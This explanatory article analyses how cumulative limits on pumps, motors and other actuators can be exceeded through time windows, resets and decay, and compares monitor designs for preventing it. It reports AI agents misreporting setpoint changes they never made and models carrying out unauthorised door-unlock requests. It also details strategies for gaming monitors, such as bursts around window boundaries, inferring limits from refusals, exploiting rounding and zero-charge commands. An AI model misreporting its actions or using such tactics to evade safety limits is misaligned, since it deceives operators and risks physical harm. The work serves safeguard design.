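# How cumulative limits on actuators can be gamed through time windows, resets and decay, and how to prevent it

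## What is a cumulative actuator limit, and why does it have to forget?

A cumulative actuator limit caps how much an actuator may do over a period of time. An actuator is any device that turns a command into a physical effect, such as a pump, motor, valve or heater. A cumulative limit applies to a total, such as how many litres a pump moves or how many times a motor starts in an hour, whereas many other safety rules apply to a single moment, such as a top speed or a maximum pressure. Engineers use cumulative limits where each action is harmless alone but the effects build up as heat, pressure, dose or wear.

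The weak point of such a limit is its period. After an hour, the count restarts or the old activity drops out of it. Whoever controls the machine and knows the rule can spread the activity so that each hour stays within the limit while the harm keeps growing. The controller can be a person at a control panel, a conventional program or an artificial intelligence. In 2026, research groups described language models that command an air-handling plant, motors at an X-ray source and robots.

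### A pump, a tank and a monitor

Suppose a pump can deliver 50 litres a minute but should add no more than 100 litres to a tank in any 60 minutes. Perhaps the tank's outlet drains about 100 litres an hour, so a faster inflow would eventually flood the room. At full rate, the pump uses up its hourly allowance in two minutes.

The controlling agent is whatever chooses the commands: a language model, a trained policy, a program or a person. Between the agent and the pump sits a monitor, a separate component that adds up what the pump has done and blocks any command that would break the limit. The amount that one command adds to the monitor's total is its charge. For the pump the natural unit is the litre, so a one-minute run has a charge of 50. The cumulative limit, L, is the largest total charge allowed within the stated period (here 100 litres), and the window, W, is the length of that period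 (here 60 minutes). If the command issued at time $t_i$ has charge $c_i$, the rule for the pump is that at every moment $t$

$$\sum_{t-W < t_i \le t} c_i \le L.$$

The words "in any 60 minutes" describe a sliding window, which always covers the last W units of time. A fixed window is simpler to build. It starts and ends at set times, such as on the hour, and the total returns to zero at each boundary. It does not quite enforce the pump's rule, because the pump can deliver 100 litres just before the hour and 100 just after, putting 200 litres into the tank in about four minutes. Designers can also use decay, in which the total falls gradually over time instead of resetting at a boundary. The best-known form is the leaky bucket, a total that rises with each charge, drains at a constant rate and may not exceed a set capacity.

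A reset is any event that sets the total back, intentionally or not, such as a power cycle, an override, a new session or a counter overflow. A latch, by contrast, is a state that stays set until an authorised party clears it, no matter how much time passes.

### Why checking each command is not enough

If the monitor checked only that no command runs the pump for more than a minute, an agent could issue sixty permitted commands an hour and deliver 3,000 litres, thirty times the intended 100. To keep the hourly total under 100 litres at one command a minute, the check would have to cap each command at about 1.7 litres. The pump could then never refill 50 litres quickly, even on a day when it had done nothing else. A cumulative limit allows the quick refill and counts it toward the total.

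*SafetyDrift* (2026) describes the same gap in AI agents' digital work. It defines "safety drift" as a sequence of actions that each look safe in isolation but together produce an unsafe outcome, such as reading an internal document that contains credentials and then sending an email. The pump is a simpler case because the danger comes from repeating one command rather than combining different ones, so a running sum is enough to detect it. The limit must still stop the agent in time. *PASTABench* (2026), a benchmark for safety monitors, criticizes existing evaluations because some judge each step alone and others judge the whole sequence only after it has ended, when nobody can intervene.

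Some hazards don't require a cumulative limit. A motor stage that must not travel past a certain point is safe if the monitor checks each target position, because the position already reflects every earlier move. The pump's monitor could likewise check the level in the tank if it had a trustworthy sensor. A cumulative limit is useful when nobody measures the quantity that does the harm, such as the heat in a motor's windings or the wear on a valve seat, or when the designers want a safeguard that still works if the sensor fails.

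### Three reasons for forgetting

A limit forgets when its total falls even though nobody has undone the past commands. It has to forget because physical systems recover, as when water drains from a tank or a motor cools. The time a system takes to lose the effect of past activity is its recovery time. A monitor that kept counting pumped water long after it had drained from the tank would block commands for no benefit.

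An insulin pump can use a cumulative limit with decay. Insulin injected under the skin can take hours to absorb and clear, so a second dose given too soon adds to the effect of the first, and blood sugar may fall dangerously low. *Interpretable Language Model for Closed-Loop Type 1 Diabetes Control* (Sarkar, 2026) tested a language model that proposes pump doses, using simulated patients. A deterministic layer between the model and the pump estimates the "insulin on board", the amount still active in the body, and reduces any dose that would push the estimate over a cap set for the patient. The estimate decays exponentially, roughly as the body clears the drug.

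In irrigation the allowance can follow the state of the field itself. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mímir*, let a language model propose how much water to apply each day and cap the amount at

$$I_{\max} = \max(0,\; FC - S - P),$$

where FC is field capacity (the most water the root zone should hold), S is the water already there and P is the rain that the soil should retain. If the soil is 10 mm short of capacity and 4 mm of rain is on the way, the cap for the day is 6 mm. Yesterday's irrigation is part of S, so it counts against today's allowance, and it stops counting as the crop and the drainage remove it. The cap works as a running total whose decay follows the physics, though it can be no better than the water-balance model behind it. The tests replayed recorded field data, so the system watered no real crop.

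A total that never fell would also eventually stop legitimate work. With a lifetime cap of 100 litres, the pump could run for only two minutes in total. Raising the cap to 10,000 litres would only delay the problem, since an agent that keeps to 100 litres an hour would run out after 100 hours. It would also weaken the safeguard, because a reckless agent could pump all 10,000 litres in 200 minutes.

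Even a well-intended cumulative limit can prevent an agent from fully carrying out a legitimate request. In *Narrow and Deep*, Joo and Kim (2026) gave language-model agents control of setpoints on a real low-humidity air-handling plant. One task was to warm a test chamber by 0.6 °C by changing the supply-air temperature setpoint, but the plant's guard capped the cumulative change of that setpoint at 3 °C. The chamber warms by only 0.15 to 0.2 °C for each degree of setpoint change, so the cap allowed a rise of about 0.5 °C, less than the operators had asked for. Runs could still succeed because the target band began at 0.3 °C.

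The last reason is limited memory. To apply a sliding window exactly, a monitor has to store the time of each recent charge so that it can drop the charge 60 minutes later. If the pump accepts one-second commands, 100 litres can arrive as 120 separate charges, each with its own time. A small controller may have room for only a single number, and even that number cannot grow for ever. A 16-bit counter of litres runs out at 65,535, which a pump running at its permitted rate reaches in about 27 days. Most simple designs save memory by discarding the timing.

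None of these reasons guarantees that the total falls at the right speed. If the tank's outlet drains only 20 litres an hour, an agent that uses its full allowance every hour adds a net 80 litres each time. After a day the tank has gained 1,920 litres, and the monitor has recorded no violation. The problem is worse for wear, because a worn bearing does not recover at all. Only the practical reasons for forgetting apply there, which is an argument for a latch and a maintenance visit.

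### What the agent can do

Strategic splitting means dividing hazardous activity into parts timed so that each part is within the limit. The threat model for judging limits against it assumes that the agent knows the rule, including L, W and the kind of window. The agent can also read the clock and choose the size and timing of every command, but it cannot rewrite the monitor's stored total, raise the limit or reach the actuator by another route.

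Keeping the limits secret would be a poor substitute for these assumptions. Joo and Kim told their agents the goal but not the limits, and the agents learned the limits from refusals. An agent at the pump could find W in much the same way, by using up its allowance and then retrying at intervals until a command went through.

The assumption that the monitor is out of the agent's reach matters more, and it rules out keeping the total inside the agent. In at least four of the 14 live runs at the air-handling plant, Joo and Kim found that agents reported setpoint changes they had not made. In one run, an agent reported five such changes during more than three hours in which it issued no commands. A total based on the agent's own account would have been wrong. Writing the rule into the model's instructions isn't safe either. Zhan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-Policy, not Auto-Skill*, gave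 models a complete written policy for unlocking a door and a tool for checking the state of the house, and the models still carried out a quarter of the unauthorised requests.

Zhan and colleagues consider two kinds of sender: an honest but confused one that overstates its authority after reading stale information, and a compromised one that deliberately attaches false claims. Their guard treats both the same way because it decides based on the sender's verified identity, the requested action and the recorded state of the house, not the text of the message. A cumulative limit can also work without determining why a command was sent, because the monitor only needs to add up charges and times.

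This is fortunate, because splitting requires no malice. An optimiser rewarded for moving water and penalised for each refusal does best by requesting exactly what the limit allows, then asking again as soon as the total falls. An efficient scheduler that wasn't designed to evade the limit would do the same, so the pattern alone doesn't prove motive. A prompt injection, which is text planted in something the agent reads and then obeys as an instruction, could produce the same timing. A fault could too, such as a program that keeps retrying a command because it never registered the first success. Whether current AI agents split activity this way is a separate empirical question.

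### Which safeguards keep a total

A language model can move motors at the Advanced Photon Source, an X-ray facility at Argonne National Laboratory, through a system called APEXA. *APEXA* (Tripathi, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes five checks that run in code before any motor command goes out. They cover the permitted range of positions, the limit switches at the ends of travel, the size of the move (the guard stops moves of more than half the range), the velocity, and the duration of a jog, which is a continuous manual-style movement. Four models were each tested on 50 adversarial scenarios with a simulated controller. None of the 200 trials produced an unsafe command with the checks in place. When the same rules were given only as a prompt, 15 trials did, nine of them by moving too far in one step.

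That is good evidence for enforcing rules in code, but it has little bearing on cumulative limits, because none of the five checks keeps a running total. A stage that may not move 60% of its range in one command can still do so in two commands of 30% each, and it can go back and forth all night. The range check keeps the position safe, but no check tracks the accumulated heat and wear. The test scenarios included a prompt injection and a runaway jog, but no long series of individually permitted moves.

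Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PhyAgentOS*, a software layer for robots, recognise the difficulty. They write that physical tasks "cannot be governed safely by validating isolated commands alone". Their answer is to supervise a whole session, a bounded task that the system can time out or cancel, with five layers of safety:

- a compatibility check before the session starts;
- "action bridges", which convert units and coordinates into the form the robot expects;
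- SafetyGuard, which examines each action or short batch of actions;
- heartbeat monitoring, which ends the session if a component stops responding;
- the robot's own limits and emergency stop.

SafetyGuard checks position, velocity, acceleration, duration and how often actions occur. The frequency check comes closest to a cumulative limit, because capping both the size and the frequency of actions also caps their total. That cap may be very loose, since one 50-litre command a minute adds up to 3,000 litres an hour. Session supervision limits how long the robot works and detects components that have stopped working. As described, no layer adds up the robot's past activity.

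A machine that deposits thin films on X-ray mirrors is a similar case. According to *Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer mirrors* (2026), its software re-checks every command against the permissions attached to the agent's key, and the hardware interlocks apply to both the agent and the human operators. Nobody has yet tested that layer against deliberate attempts to break it.

The air-handling plant's safety layer has both kinds of safeguard. It checks that each command uses a permitted setpoint, value and step, and it enforces a waiting time between changes, an hourly limit on change and a cumulative limit. In Joo and Kim's live runs, the layer refused 25 of the 61 commands it received. Fifteen named a setpoint that the run did not allow, one took too large a step, and nine exceeded the cumulative limit, which only a running total can detect. One run ended after five refusals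 in a row because the agent kept requesting changes after it had reached the limit.

The plant also shows why an hourly total may need a longer one alongside it. The chamber responds to a change in the supply air with a time constant of about three hours, so only about 28% of the eventual effect occurs in the first hour. After that hour, the hourly total no longer includes the change, even though most of the warming is still to come.

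## How much can pass while every period stays within its limit?

The pump may move no more than 100 litres in any 60-minute period. A monitor that uses a simpler rule can let more through without recording a violation. To find out how much more, we calculate the largest total charge that an agent could fit, without a refusal, into an interval of any length T starting at any moment. Everyday use will seldom come near that figure, but an agent that knows the rule can aim for it.

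### Fixed windows

A fixed-window monitor needs only two numbers, the running total and the start time of the current window. Telecommunications engineers, who faced the same problem when policing data traffic, call the fixed window a jumping window and the sliding window a moving window. *Performance Characterizations of Traffic Monitoring, and Associated Control, Mechanisms* (Berger, Eckberg and colleagues, 1990) describes both.

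The worst case comes from counting boundaries. They are W apart, so an interval of length T can contain at most $\lceil T/W \rceil$ of them, where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. (The interval includes its first moment but not its last, so an interval of exactly W contains exactly one boundary.) The number of windows that an interval touches is at most one more than the number of boundaries inside it. Each window holds at most L, so the total in the interval is at most

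$$\left(\left\lceil \frac{T}{W} \right\rceil + 1\right) L.$$

For T = W this comes to 2L. The pump reaches that total in its four-minute burst across the hour, delivering 100 litres from 10:58 to 11:00 and another 100 by 11:02. The monitor records 100 litres for each hour. The outlet removes less than 7 litres during the burst, so a tank with 150 litres of free space overflows.

The excess is proportionally smaller over longer intervals. The formula gives 300 litres in 64 minutes (a burst at the end of one hour, a full allowance in the next, and a burst at the start of the third) and 2,500 litres in 24 hours, compared with the 2,400 litres a day that an exact monitor would allow. The fixed window therefore lets through one extra allowance however long the interval is, but that extra allowance can arrive within minutes.

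No stream of activity can exceed this factor of two. *Asymptotics for Open-Loop Window Flow Control* (Berger and Whitt, 1994) gives a short proof. Any interval of one window's length lies inside two consecutive fixed windows, so it holds at most twice the content of the busiest one. Most of the paper concerns random traffic, for which the busiest sliding window holds only slightly more than the busiest fixed window when the windows are long. For example, if arrivals come at random for a million seconds, averaging one per second, the paper's approximations put the busiest fixed window of 5,000 seconds about 4% above the average and the busiest sliding one about 5% above it. A designer who tests a fixed window by replaying logs of ordinary use may therefore conclude that it performs almost as well as a sliding one, even though an agent that times its commands can fit up to twice the limit into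 one window's length.

Guan (2026), in *Designing Scalable Rate Limiting Systems*, describes the doubling as a known fault of fixed windows on web servers, where the same arithmetic applies to requests instead of litres. Apache APISIX is an open-source program that filters web requests. Its guide, *API Gateway Rate Limiting*, says that fixed windows are still widely used because they are simple and need few computing resources. APISIX's own request counter uses one by default.

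### Slower flow, a smaller limit, a hidden boundary

Reducing the pump's flow rate slows the burst down without making it smaller. At r litres a minute, the two allowances take 2L/r minutes to deliver, so the most that can enter the tank in any stretch of length W is

$$\min(2L,\; rW).$$

The 200 litres take 4 minutes at 50 litres a minute, 20 minutes at 10 litres a minute, and the whole hour at 3.3 litres a minute. The hourly total starts to fall only below that last rate, and it doesn't reach 100 litres until the flow is down to about 1.7 litres a minute, where the counter is redundant. Slowing the burst still helps somewhat, because an operator has more time to notice it and the outlet has more time to drain the tank. At 10 litres a minute the tank gains about 167 litres, compared with 193 at 50 litres a minute.

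A second, shorter window has a similar effect. *Rate Limiting Strategies*, part of the documentation for limits, an open-source rate-limiting library, recommends pairing a limit of 10 requests a minute with one of 2 requests a second. *RateLimit header fields for HTTP* (Polli, Martinez and Miller, 2026), a draft internet standard, gives the same advice for long windows, since a client might use up most of its quota quickly "by chance or on purpose". Suppose the pump also has a limit of 50 litres in each quarter of an hour. The agent delivers 50 litres just before 10:45, 50 before 11:00, 50 after 11:00 and 50 just after 11:15. It still delivers 200 litres, but over 32 minutes instead of four.

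Halving the limit to 50 litres in each fixed hour works, because no 60-minute stretch can then contain more than 100. But it also restricts legitimate use to a sustained 50 litres an hour, half of what the tank can take. The restriction is uneven too. An agent that needs 100 litres at 10:30 gets 50 and waits half an hour for the rest, while an agent that times its pumping to just before and just after the hour can still have 100 litres in two minutes. For a pump that rarely needs more than 50 litres an hour, these drawbacks may be acceptable in exchange for a monitor that stores just two numbers.

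Hiding the boundary is a weaker remedy, because an agent can infer it from refusals, just as it can infer the window's length. If the boundaries are an hour apart, an agent that finds one can calculate the rest.

If the monitor moves the boundary between periods at random, the agent can no longer plan a four-minute burst, but it can still release 200 litres. It releases 100 litres at any time, retries until a command succeeds, and then releases 100 more. Suppose the reset is equally likely to come at any moment in the hour after the first burst. The second burst then begins half an hour later on average, and about one time in 30 it begins within two minutes. An agent that keeps trying will eventually produce something close to the original burst. That may be tolerable for a web server, but it is hard to accept when the result is a flooded room.

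Some software makes the boundary easier to exploit by letting the agent choose when it falls. The limits documentation describes a fixed-window strategy in which the window opens with the first request and lasts for a set time. Running the pump for one second at 10:00 uses about 0.8 litres of the 100-litre limit and opens a window that closes at 11:00. The agent can then deliver the other 99.2 litres just before 11:00 and another 100 just after, for a total of about 199 litres in four minutes.

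The draft by Polli and colleagues sets out standard fields in which a web server openly tells each client how much quota remains and for how many seconds. The draft suggests adding some random variation to the announced time to stop a crowd of clients from returning at the same instant. That purpose has little to do with a single client trying to exceed the limit.

### The exact sliding window

An exact monitor keeps a list of recent charges and their times. It deletes each charge once it is W old and allows a new one only if the total stays within L. Each charge expires on its own schedule, so there is no common reset that the agent can exploit by acting just before and just after it.

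The bound is also easy to derive. Cut an interval of length T into $\lceil T/W \rceil$ pieces, none longer than W. Each piece contains at most L, so the whole interval contains at most

$$\left\lceil \frac{T}{W} \right\rceil L.$$

Keeping a list of past commands takes memory. Guan calculates that for a web service with a million users and a limit of 100 requests each, the lists need 800 megabytes at 8 bytes per stored time, compared with 16 megabytes for fixed windows. One pump needs only about 2 kilobytes for its 120 one-second charges, at 16 bytes for each time and amount, and methods that use less memory can also give a firm guarantee. The designer must also decide what happens when the list is full. If the pump accepted commands for a single millilitre, an agent could create 100,000 entries without exceeding 100 litres. If the monitor then dropped the oldest entries to make room, the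 agent could erase the record of its own earlier use. Refusing further commands is the safe choice, and a minimum charge per command keeps the list short.

In motor protection, the list of stored times is short anyway. A large motor draws several times its normal current as it starts, so repeated starts can overheat it. General Electric's (GE) 869 motor protection relay can count starts over a sliding interval. According to GE's *MI-869 Instruction Manual*, the user chooses a maximum of 1 to 16 starts and an interval of 1 to 300 minutes, with 3 starts in 60 minutes as the default. Each start counts as one, so a monitor of this kind never needs to store more than 16 start times. Failed attempts to start also count, which makes sense because they heat the windings too.

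The relay compares the count with the maximum after every start and again when the motor stops. If the motor has used up its starts, the relay blocks the next one for a time equal to

$$\text{lockout} = \text{interval} - \text{time since the oldest start in the interval}.$$

In the manual's example, the limit is 2 starts in 60 minutes. The motor starts at minute 0 and again at minute 17, then stops at minute 33. The oldest start is then 33 minutes old, so the lockout lasts 60 − 33 = 27 minutes and ends at minute 60. The motor can then start once. If it stops soon afterwards, it has to wait until minute 77, when the start at minute 17 is 60 minutes old. No 60-minute stretch contains a third start unless someone uses the emergency override, which erases old starts from the record.

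Under an exact window, the agent can still use its whole allowance at once, which for the pump means 100 litres in two minutes. Each charge expires an hour after it is made, so the agent can repeat the burst an hour later. The two bursts put 200 litres into the tank in 62 minutes, which the bound allows because 62 minutes is longer than one window. The agent can repeat this indefinitely, adding 2,400 litres a day or 876,000 litres a year. No way of counting within the window protects against a hazard that lasts longer than the window.

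The same is true of the motor. With the default settings, an agent could start it three times within a few minutes, wait for the hour to pass and do it again, for 72 starts a day. GE's *869 Advanced Motor Control* (2014) explains that the relay can also enforce a minimum time between starts and a delay after each stop, and can block a start when too little thermal capacity remains. A minimum gap of 15 minutes would spread out the starts but still allow 72 a day. The thermal check limits the heat itself, provided the relay estimates it correctly.

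The guarantee also depends on when the monitor dates each charge. A motor start is nearly instantaneous, but a pump run takes time. Suppose the agent asks for 100 litres spread over 59 minutes, and the monitor dates the full charge at the start of the run, 10:00. At 11:00 the charge expires and the agent delivers another 100 litres at full speed. Between 10:02 and 11:02 the tank receives about 197 litres, because most of the first 100 litres arrived well after the recorded time. To prevent this, the monitor should count the full charge from the start of the run and begin the 60-minute countdown to its expiry only when the pump stops.

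### The two-counter approximation

Many web services use a compromise that needs hardly more memory than a fixed window. The monitor keeps the total of the current fixed window, C, and the total of the previous one, P. If a fraction x of the current window has passed, it estimates the sliding total as

$$E = (1 - x)P + C$$

and blocks commands that would take E above L.

*How we built rate limiting capable of scaling to millions of domains*, by the Cloudflare engineer Desgats, gives the example of a limit of 50 requests a minute. A client sent 42 requests in the previous minute and has sent 18 in the first 15 seconds of this one. Three quarters of the previous minute still lies within the last 60 seconds, so the estimated count for those 60 seconds is 42 × 0.75 + 18 = 49.5, just under the limit. Cloudflare, which filters traffic for millions of websites, chose this method partly because its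 shared storage could do little more than read, write and increment a number, while a leaky bucket would have needed several operations in one uninterrupted step.

The formula assumes that the client spread its requests evenly over the previous window, as both Desgats and the database company Upstash point out in their descriptions. An agent can make that assumption as wrong as possible. It stays idle for most of one window and spends L just before the boundary. After a fraction x of the next window, the estimate counts only (1 − x)L of that burst, which leaves room for new charges of xL. But the whole burst is still less than one window old. The true total is therefore

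$$L + xL = (1 + x)L,$$

which approaches 2L as x approaches 1.

The pump's first burst runs from 10:58 to 11:00. The monitor's estimate then falls by about 1.7 litres a minute, so the agent can pump that much each minute without a refusal. By 11:58 it has added another 96.7 litres. The tank has received about 197 litres in 60 minutes, and the estimate has never exceeded 100. The total falls short of 200 because the first burst takes two minutes. In general, the worst case for a fast pump is 2L − L²/(rW), so a faster pump gets closer to 2L.

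The errors Cloudflare measured were much smaller than the possible excess of nearly 100%. Desgats reports that, across 400 million requests from 270,000 sources, the method wrongly allowed or blocked 0.003% of requests, and its estimate differed from the true rate by 6% on average. Three sources got through with rates above the threshold, all by less than 15%. These are good results for live web traffic, but they provide little evidence about an agent that arranges its activity around the formula, since few of the sources can have had a reason to do so.

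The two-counter rule removes the sudden doubling. Apache APISIX describes it as accurate "without boundary spikes", and is right about the spikes. An interval that crosses one boundary and ends b minutes after it can contain at most L(1 + b/W). The four-minute burst that delivered 200 litres under a fixed window delivers about 103 litres under this rule. The rule is also never looser than a fixed window with the same limit, because the estimate always includes the whole current total.

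Rounding can undo part of the improvement. The limits library rounds the estimate down to a whole number and accepts a request if the result is below the limit. This hardly matters with a limit of 100, but it does if a designer borrows the formula for a motor limited to three starts an hour. After three starts just before 11:00, the estimate a moment after 11:00 is slightly less than 3. It rounds down to 2, so the monitor allows a fourth start at once. It allows a fifth just after 11:20 and a sixth just after 11:40. That makes six starts in about 43 minutes, the full 2L. Without the rounding, and with each new start included in the estimate before the check, the agent would get five in an hour. The same documentation also warns that an attacker can bypass limits during the first sampling period when the software keeps its counts in certain kinds of storage.

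The table gives the worst-case volumes, in litres, for the pump running at 50 litres a minute. The last column assumes a tank that starts empty and drains 100 litres an hour whenever it contains water.

| Rule | In 4 minutes | In 60 minutes | In 24 hours | Highest level in the tank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed window, L = 100 | 200 | 200 | 2,500 | 193 |
| Fixed window, L = 50 | 100 | 100 | 1,250 | 97 |
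| Two counters, L = 100 | 103 | 197 | 2,497 | 97 |
| Exact sliding window, L = 100 | 100 | 100 | 2,400 | 97 |

The two-counter rule lets nearly twice the limit through in an hour, yet the tank rises no higher than under an exact window (last column), because the extra water arrives at 100 litres an hour and the outlet removes it at the same rate. If a partial blockage cut the outlet's flow to 20 litres an hour, the two-counter pattern would leave about 177 litres in the tank at 11:58, compared with about 99 after a single permitted burst under the exact window. An approximation that is harmless for one physical system can therefore be dangerous for another, and measuring its error on past traffic won't reveal which systems it is safe for.

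### What telecommunications engineers found

In the early 1990s, engineers compared these rules in some detail for asynchronous transfer mode (ATM) networks, which carried voice, video and data in small, equal-sized packets called cells. Each user agreed on a traffic level when a connection began, and a "policing" function then checked every cell against that level. The problem resembles the pump's, because each cell acts as a charge against a limit and the sender might exceed that limit.

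Rathgeb (1991), in *Modeling and performance comparison of policing mechanisms for ATM networks*, compared five rules: the leaky bucket, the jumping window, a variant called the triggered jumping window, the moving window, and an exponentially weighted moving average, in which the weight of past windows fades step by step. *A Flexible Traffic Shaper for High Speed Networks*, by Radhakrishnan, Raghavan and Agrawala, reports that Rathgeb judged the rules by how often they detected violations, how sensitive they were to overload, how fast they reacted, and how much traffic they admitted in the worst case. According to this summary, the leaky bucket and the moving average were the most promising for bursty traffic, but the moving average reacted most slowly and was more complicated to build than the others.

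Rathgeb's first study used mathematical models of traffic. A later one, *Policing of realistic VBR video traffic in an ATM network* (Rathgeb, 1993), tested three of the rules on measured data from videophone calls, video conferences and entertainment video. The leaky bucket again performed better than the jumping and moving windows. All three were hard to set up properly because nobody knew a video's key parameters when the connection began, and a single busy scene could change them considerably. Castelli, Forcina and Tonietti (1992) studied the narrower problem of policing the peak rate of a steady source whose cells arrive with irregular delays, and concluded that the leaky bucket gave tighter control than the jumping window.

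The result is more surprising for the moving window, which is exact, than for the jumping window. Berger and Whitt offer an explanation in *A comparison of the sliding window and the leaky bucket* (1995). They took a stream of arrivals, chose a window length, and set the lowest limit that rejected nothing. They then gave a leaky bucket the same average rate and the smallest capacity that also admitted the whole stream. With both tuned to the same legitimate traffic, the sliding window admitted larger bursts than the leaky bucket.

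Suppose the pump normally delivers 50 litres every half hour. A 60-minute sliding window must then allow 100 litres, and an agent can pump all of them in one burst. A leaky bucket that drains 100 litres an hour needs a capacity of only 50 litres, because it empties between deliveries. Both rules permit the normal deliveries and the same average, but the bucket limits a single large burst to little more than 50 litres.

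These studies mostly measured how well a rule separates normal traffic from excessive traffic, and they accepted some error in both directions. Berger and colleagues warned that a monitor that must avoid false alarms needs a margin above the agreed level, and that a "sophisticated and malicious end-device" could use that margin to send too much all the time without detection. Since no scheme they considered could tell the two kinds of traffic apart reliably, they preferred to mark excess cells and discard them only if the network became congested. Nobody can mark a litre of pumped water and take it back out of the tank if the level gets too high, so a pump's monitor has to apply the limit before the water flows.

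## What does a limit that fades with time let through?

A monitor that uses decay stores only the current total and the time of the last update. It doesn't need a list of past charges, because its total falls continuously.

### The leaky bucket

A leaky bucket has a capacity b and a drain rate r. When a command with charge c arrives, the monitor first works out how far the total X has fallen in the time Δt since the last update:

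$$X \leftarrow \max(0,\; X - r\,\Delta t).$$

It then allows the command only if X + c is no more than b, and adds c to the total if so.

If the pump's limit is a leaky bucket that holds 100 litres and drains 100 litres an hour, a two-minute burst can fill it. After that, the agent can pump only as fast as the bucket drains, about 1.7 litres a minute.

The most that can pass in an interval of length T follows from simple bookkeeping. Every litre that enters the bucket during the interval either drains out before the end or is still there at the end. At most rT can drain and at most b can remain, so the total is at most

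$$b + rT.$$

An agent reaches this bound by starting with an empty bucket, filling it at once and then topping it up as it drains. For the pump, that comes to 200 litres in an hour, the same as the fixed window's worst case. But the fixed window let all 200 litres through in four minutes, while the bucket lets through about 107 in the same time.

The derivation holds no matter when the interval starts. No large allowance returns all at once, so an agent gains nothing by timing its commands to the clock. It does gain by waiting, because the room in the bucket grows by rw over an idle time w, until the bucket is empty and the full burst is available again. The pump's bucket takes an hour to empty, so the agent can repeat its burst every hour, as it could under a sliding window.

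If the rule is "no more than 100 litres in any 60 minutes", the bucket's capacity b and drain rate r must satisfy b + r × 1 hour ≤ 100. A 50-litre bucket that drains 50 litres an hour meets this condition, as does a 20-litre bucket that drains 80. At the limit, each extra litre of burst lowers the allowed steady rate by a litre an hour. The exact sliding window allows both a 100-litre burst and a steady 100 litres an hour, but it has to store the list. The bucket that Berger and Whitt's comparison suggested for the pump, with a capacity of 50 litres and a drain of 100 litres an hour, can pass 150 litres in an hour, 50 more than the rule allows.

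The literal rule may be stricter than the hazard requires. The 100-litre bucket drains at 100 litres an hour, the same rate as the tank's outlet, so its level matches the tank's if the tank starts empty and the outlet is clear. The tank then never holds more than 100 litres, even in an hour when 200 enter it. If a blockage cuts the outlet to 20 litres an hour, the same inflow leaves 180 litres in the tank after an hour, while the monitor's total still reads 100.

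Programmers often write the rule as a token bucket, which counts down instead of up but allows exactly the same commands. The monitor stores the remaining room as "tokens". Each command uses up tokens, and new ones arrive at rate r until there are b of them. The cap on tokens and the zero in the formula above both stop room from building up without limit during idle time, so omitting either creates a serious hole. Without the zero, the pump's total would be −1,000 litres after ten idle hours, and the agent could pump about 1,100 litres in one go.

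### Exponential decay

A total can also shrink by a fixed fraction in each unit of time. After one time constant τ without new charges, about 37% of the total is left. The monitor allows a command only if the new total stays at or below a ceiling θ.

The same bookkeeping gives the bound. At any moment the total falls at the rate X/τ, which is never more than θ/τ. Over an interval T at most θT/τ can fade away, and at most θ can remain at the end. The charges in the interval therefore add up to at most

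$$\theta + \frac{\theta T}{\tau} = \theta\left(1 + \frac{T}{\tau}\right).$$

An agent can sustain a rate of θ/τ indefinitely by holding the total at the ceiling. With a ceiling θ of 100 litres and a time constant τ of 60 minutes, the pump can deliver at most 200 litres in any one hour and can sustain 100 litres an hour.

Those are the leaky bucket's figures, but the two rules differ when an agent waits. The bucket drains at its full rate until it is empty, while the exponential total drains that fast only at the ceiling and slows down as it falls. An hour after a full burst, the bucket has room for 100 litres and the exponential total has room for 63, rising to only 95 after three hours. Under exponential decay, an agent that pumps in hourly bursts therefore gets about 63 litres each time after the first, while one that pumps steadily gets 100 litres an hour. With the same capacity and sustainable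 rate, exponential decay never allows a sequence of commands that the bucket would block.

The table gives worst-case volumes in litres for the same pump and tank as in the earlier table. The last column shows how much the agent can pump at once after a full burst and then an idle hour.

| Rule | In 4 minutes | In 60 minutes | In 24 hours | Highest level in the tank | Room after an idle hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
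| Leaky bucket, b = 100, r = 100 an hour | 107 | 200 | 2,500 | 100 | 100 |
| Leaky bucket, b = 50, r = 50 an hour | 53 | 100 | 1,250 | 49 | 50 |
| Exponential, θ = 100, τ = 60 minutes | 105 | 198 | 2,498 | 98 | 63 |
| Exponential, θ = 50, τ = 60 minutes | 53 | 100 | 1,250 | 49 | 32 |

Designers who think in half-lives need to convert them to time constants. A half-life of 60 minutes corresponds to a time constant of about 87 minutes and a sustainable rate of 69 litres an hour. If someone enters the system's 60-minute physical half-life as the time constant, the pump can run 44% faster than the system recovers.

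### Waiting out a block

Some monitors keep a risk score instead of a sum of charges. A suspicious event raises the score, and the monitor blocks risky actions until the score has faded. *Safety Does Not Compose* (Wu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) analyses this design for AI agents that work unattended through many iterations of a task, focusing on how long an adversary has to behave well before the block lifts.

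Suppose an event sets the score to ρ, each step multiplies the score by a factor γ below 1, and the monitor blocks while the score is at or above a threshold θ. After k quiet steps the score is ργ^k. It is below θ once k exceeds log(ρ/θ)/log(1/γ), and the first whole number above that value is

$$k^* = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(\rho/\theta)}{\log(1/\gamma)} \right\rfloor + 1,$$

where the brackets mean rounding down. With ρ = 0.8, γ = 0.7 and θ = 0.5, the ratio of logarithms is about 1.32, so the wait is two steps. The score goes from 0.8 to 0.56, which still blocks, and then to 0.392, which doesn't.

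The formula doesn't include the length of the task. If the event happens in the first iteration, the gate is open for the last eight iterations of a 10-iteration task and the last 998 of a 1,000-iteration task. Stronger evidence hardly helps, because the wait grows only with the logarithm of ρ, so a score of 1 would also fade in two steps. If ρ is below θ/γ (about 0.71 here), the score drops under the threshold at the next step, so the decaying score blocks no longer than one that resets after every step.

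Slower fading lengthens the wait to 47 steps at γ = 0.99 and 470 at γ = 0.999. But the wait is still fixed, so a patient agent can wait it out, and a false alarm holds up legitimate work for just as long. For an exponential total that fades continuously, the same calculation gives a wait of τ ln(ρ/θ). An agent at the pump's 100-litre ceiling must wait about 42 minutes to pump another 50 litres, compared with 30 minutes under the leaky bucket.

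How fast the total fades depends on what counts as a step. Wu and colleagues apply the factor once per iteration, because applying it at every phase within an iteration would speed up the forgetting. A physical monitor has a similar flaw if it reduces the total whenever a command arrives instead of as time passes. With γ = 0.7, an agent at the pump could send 20 commands for zero litres and bring a total of 100 litres down to less than a tenth of a litre within seconds.

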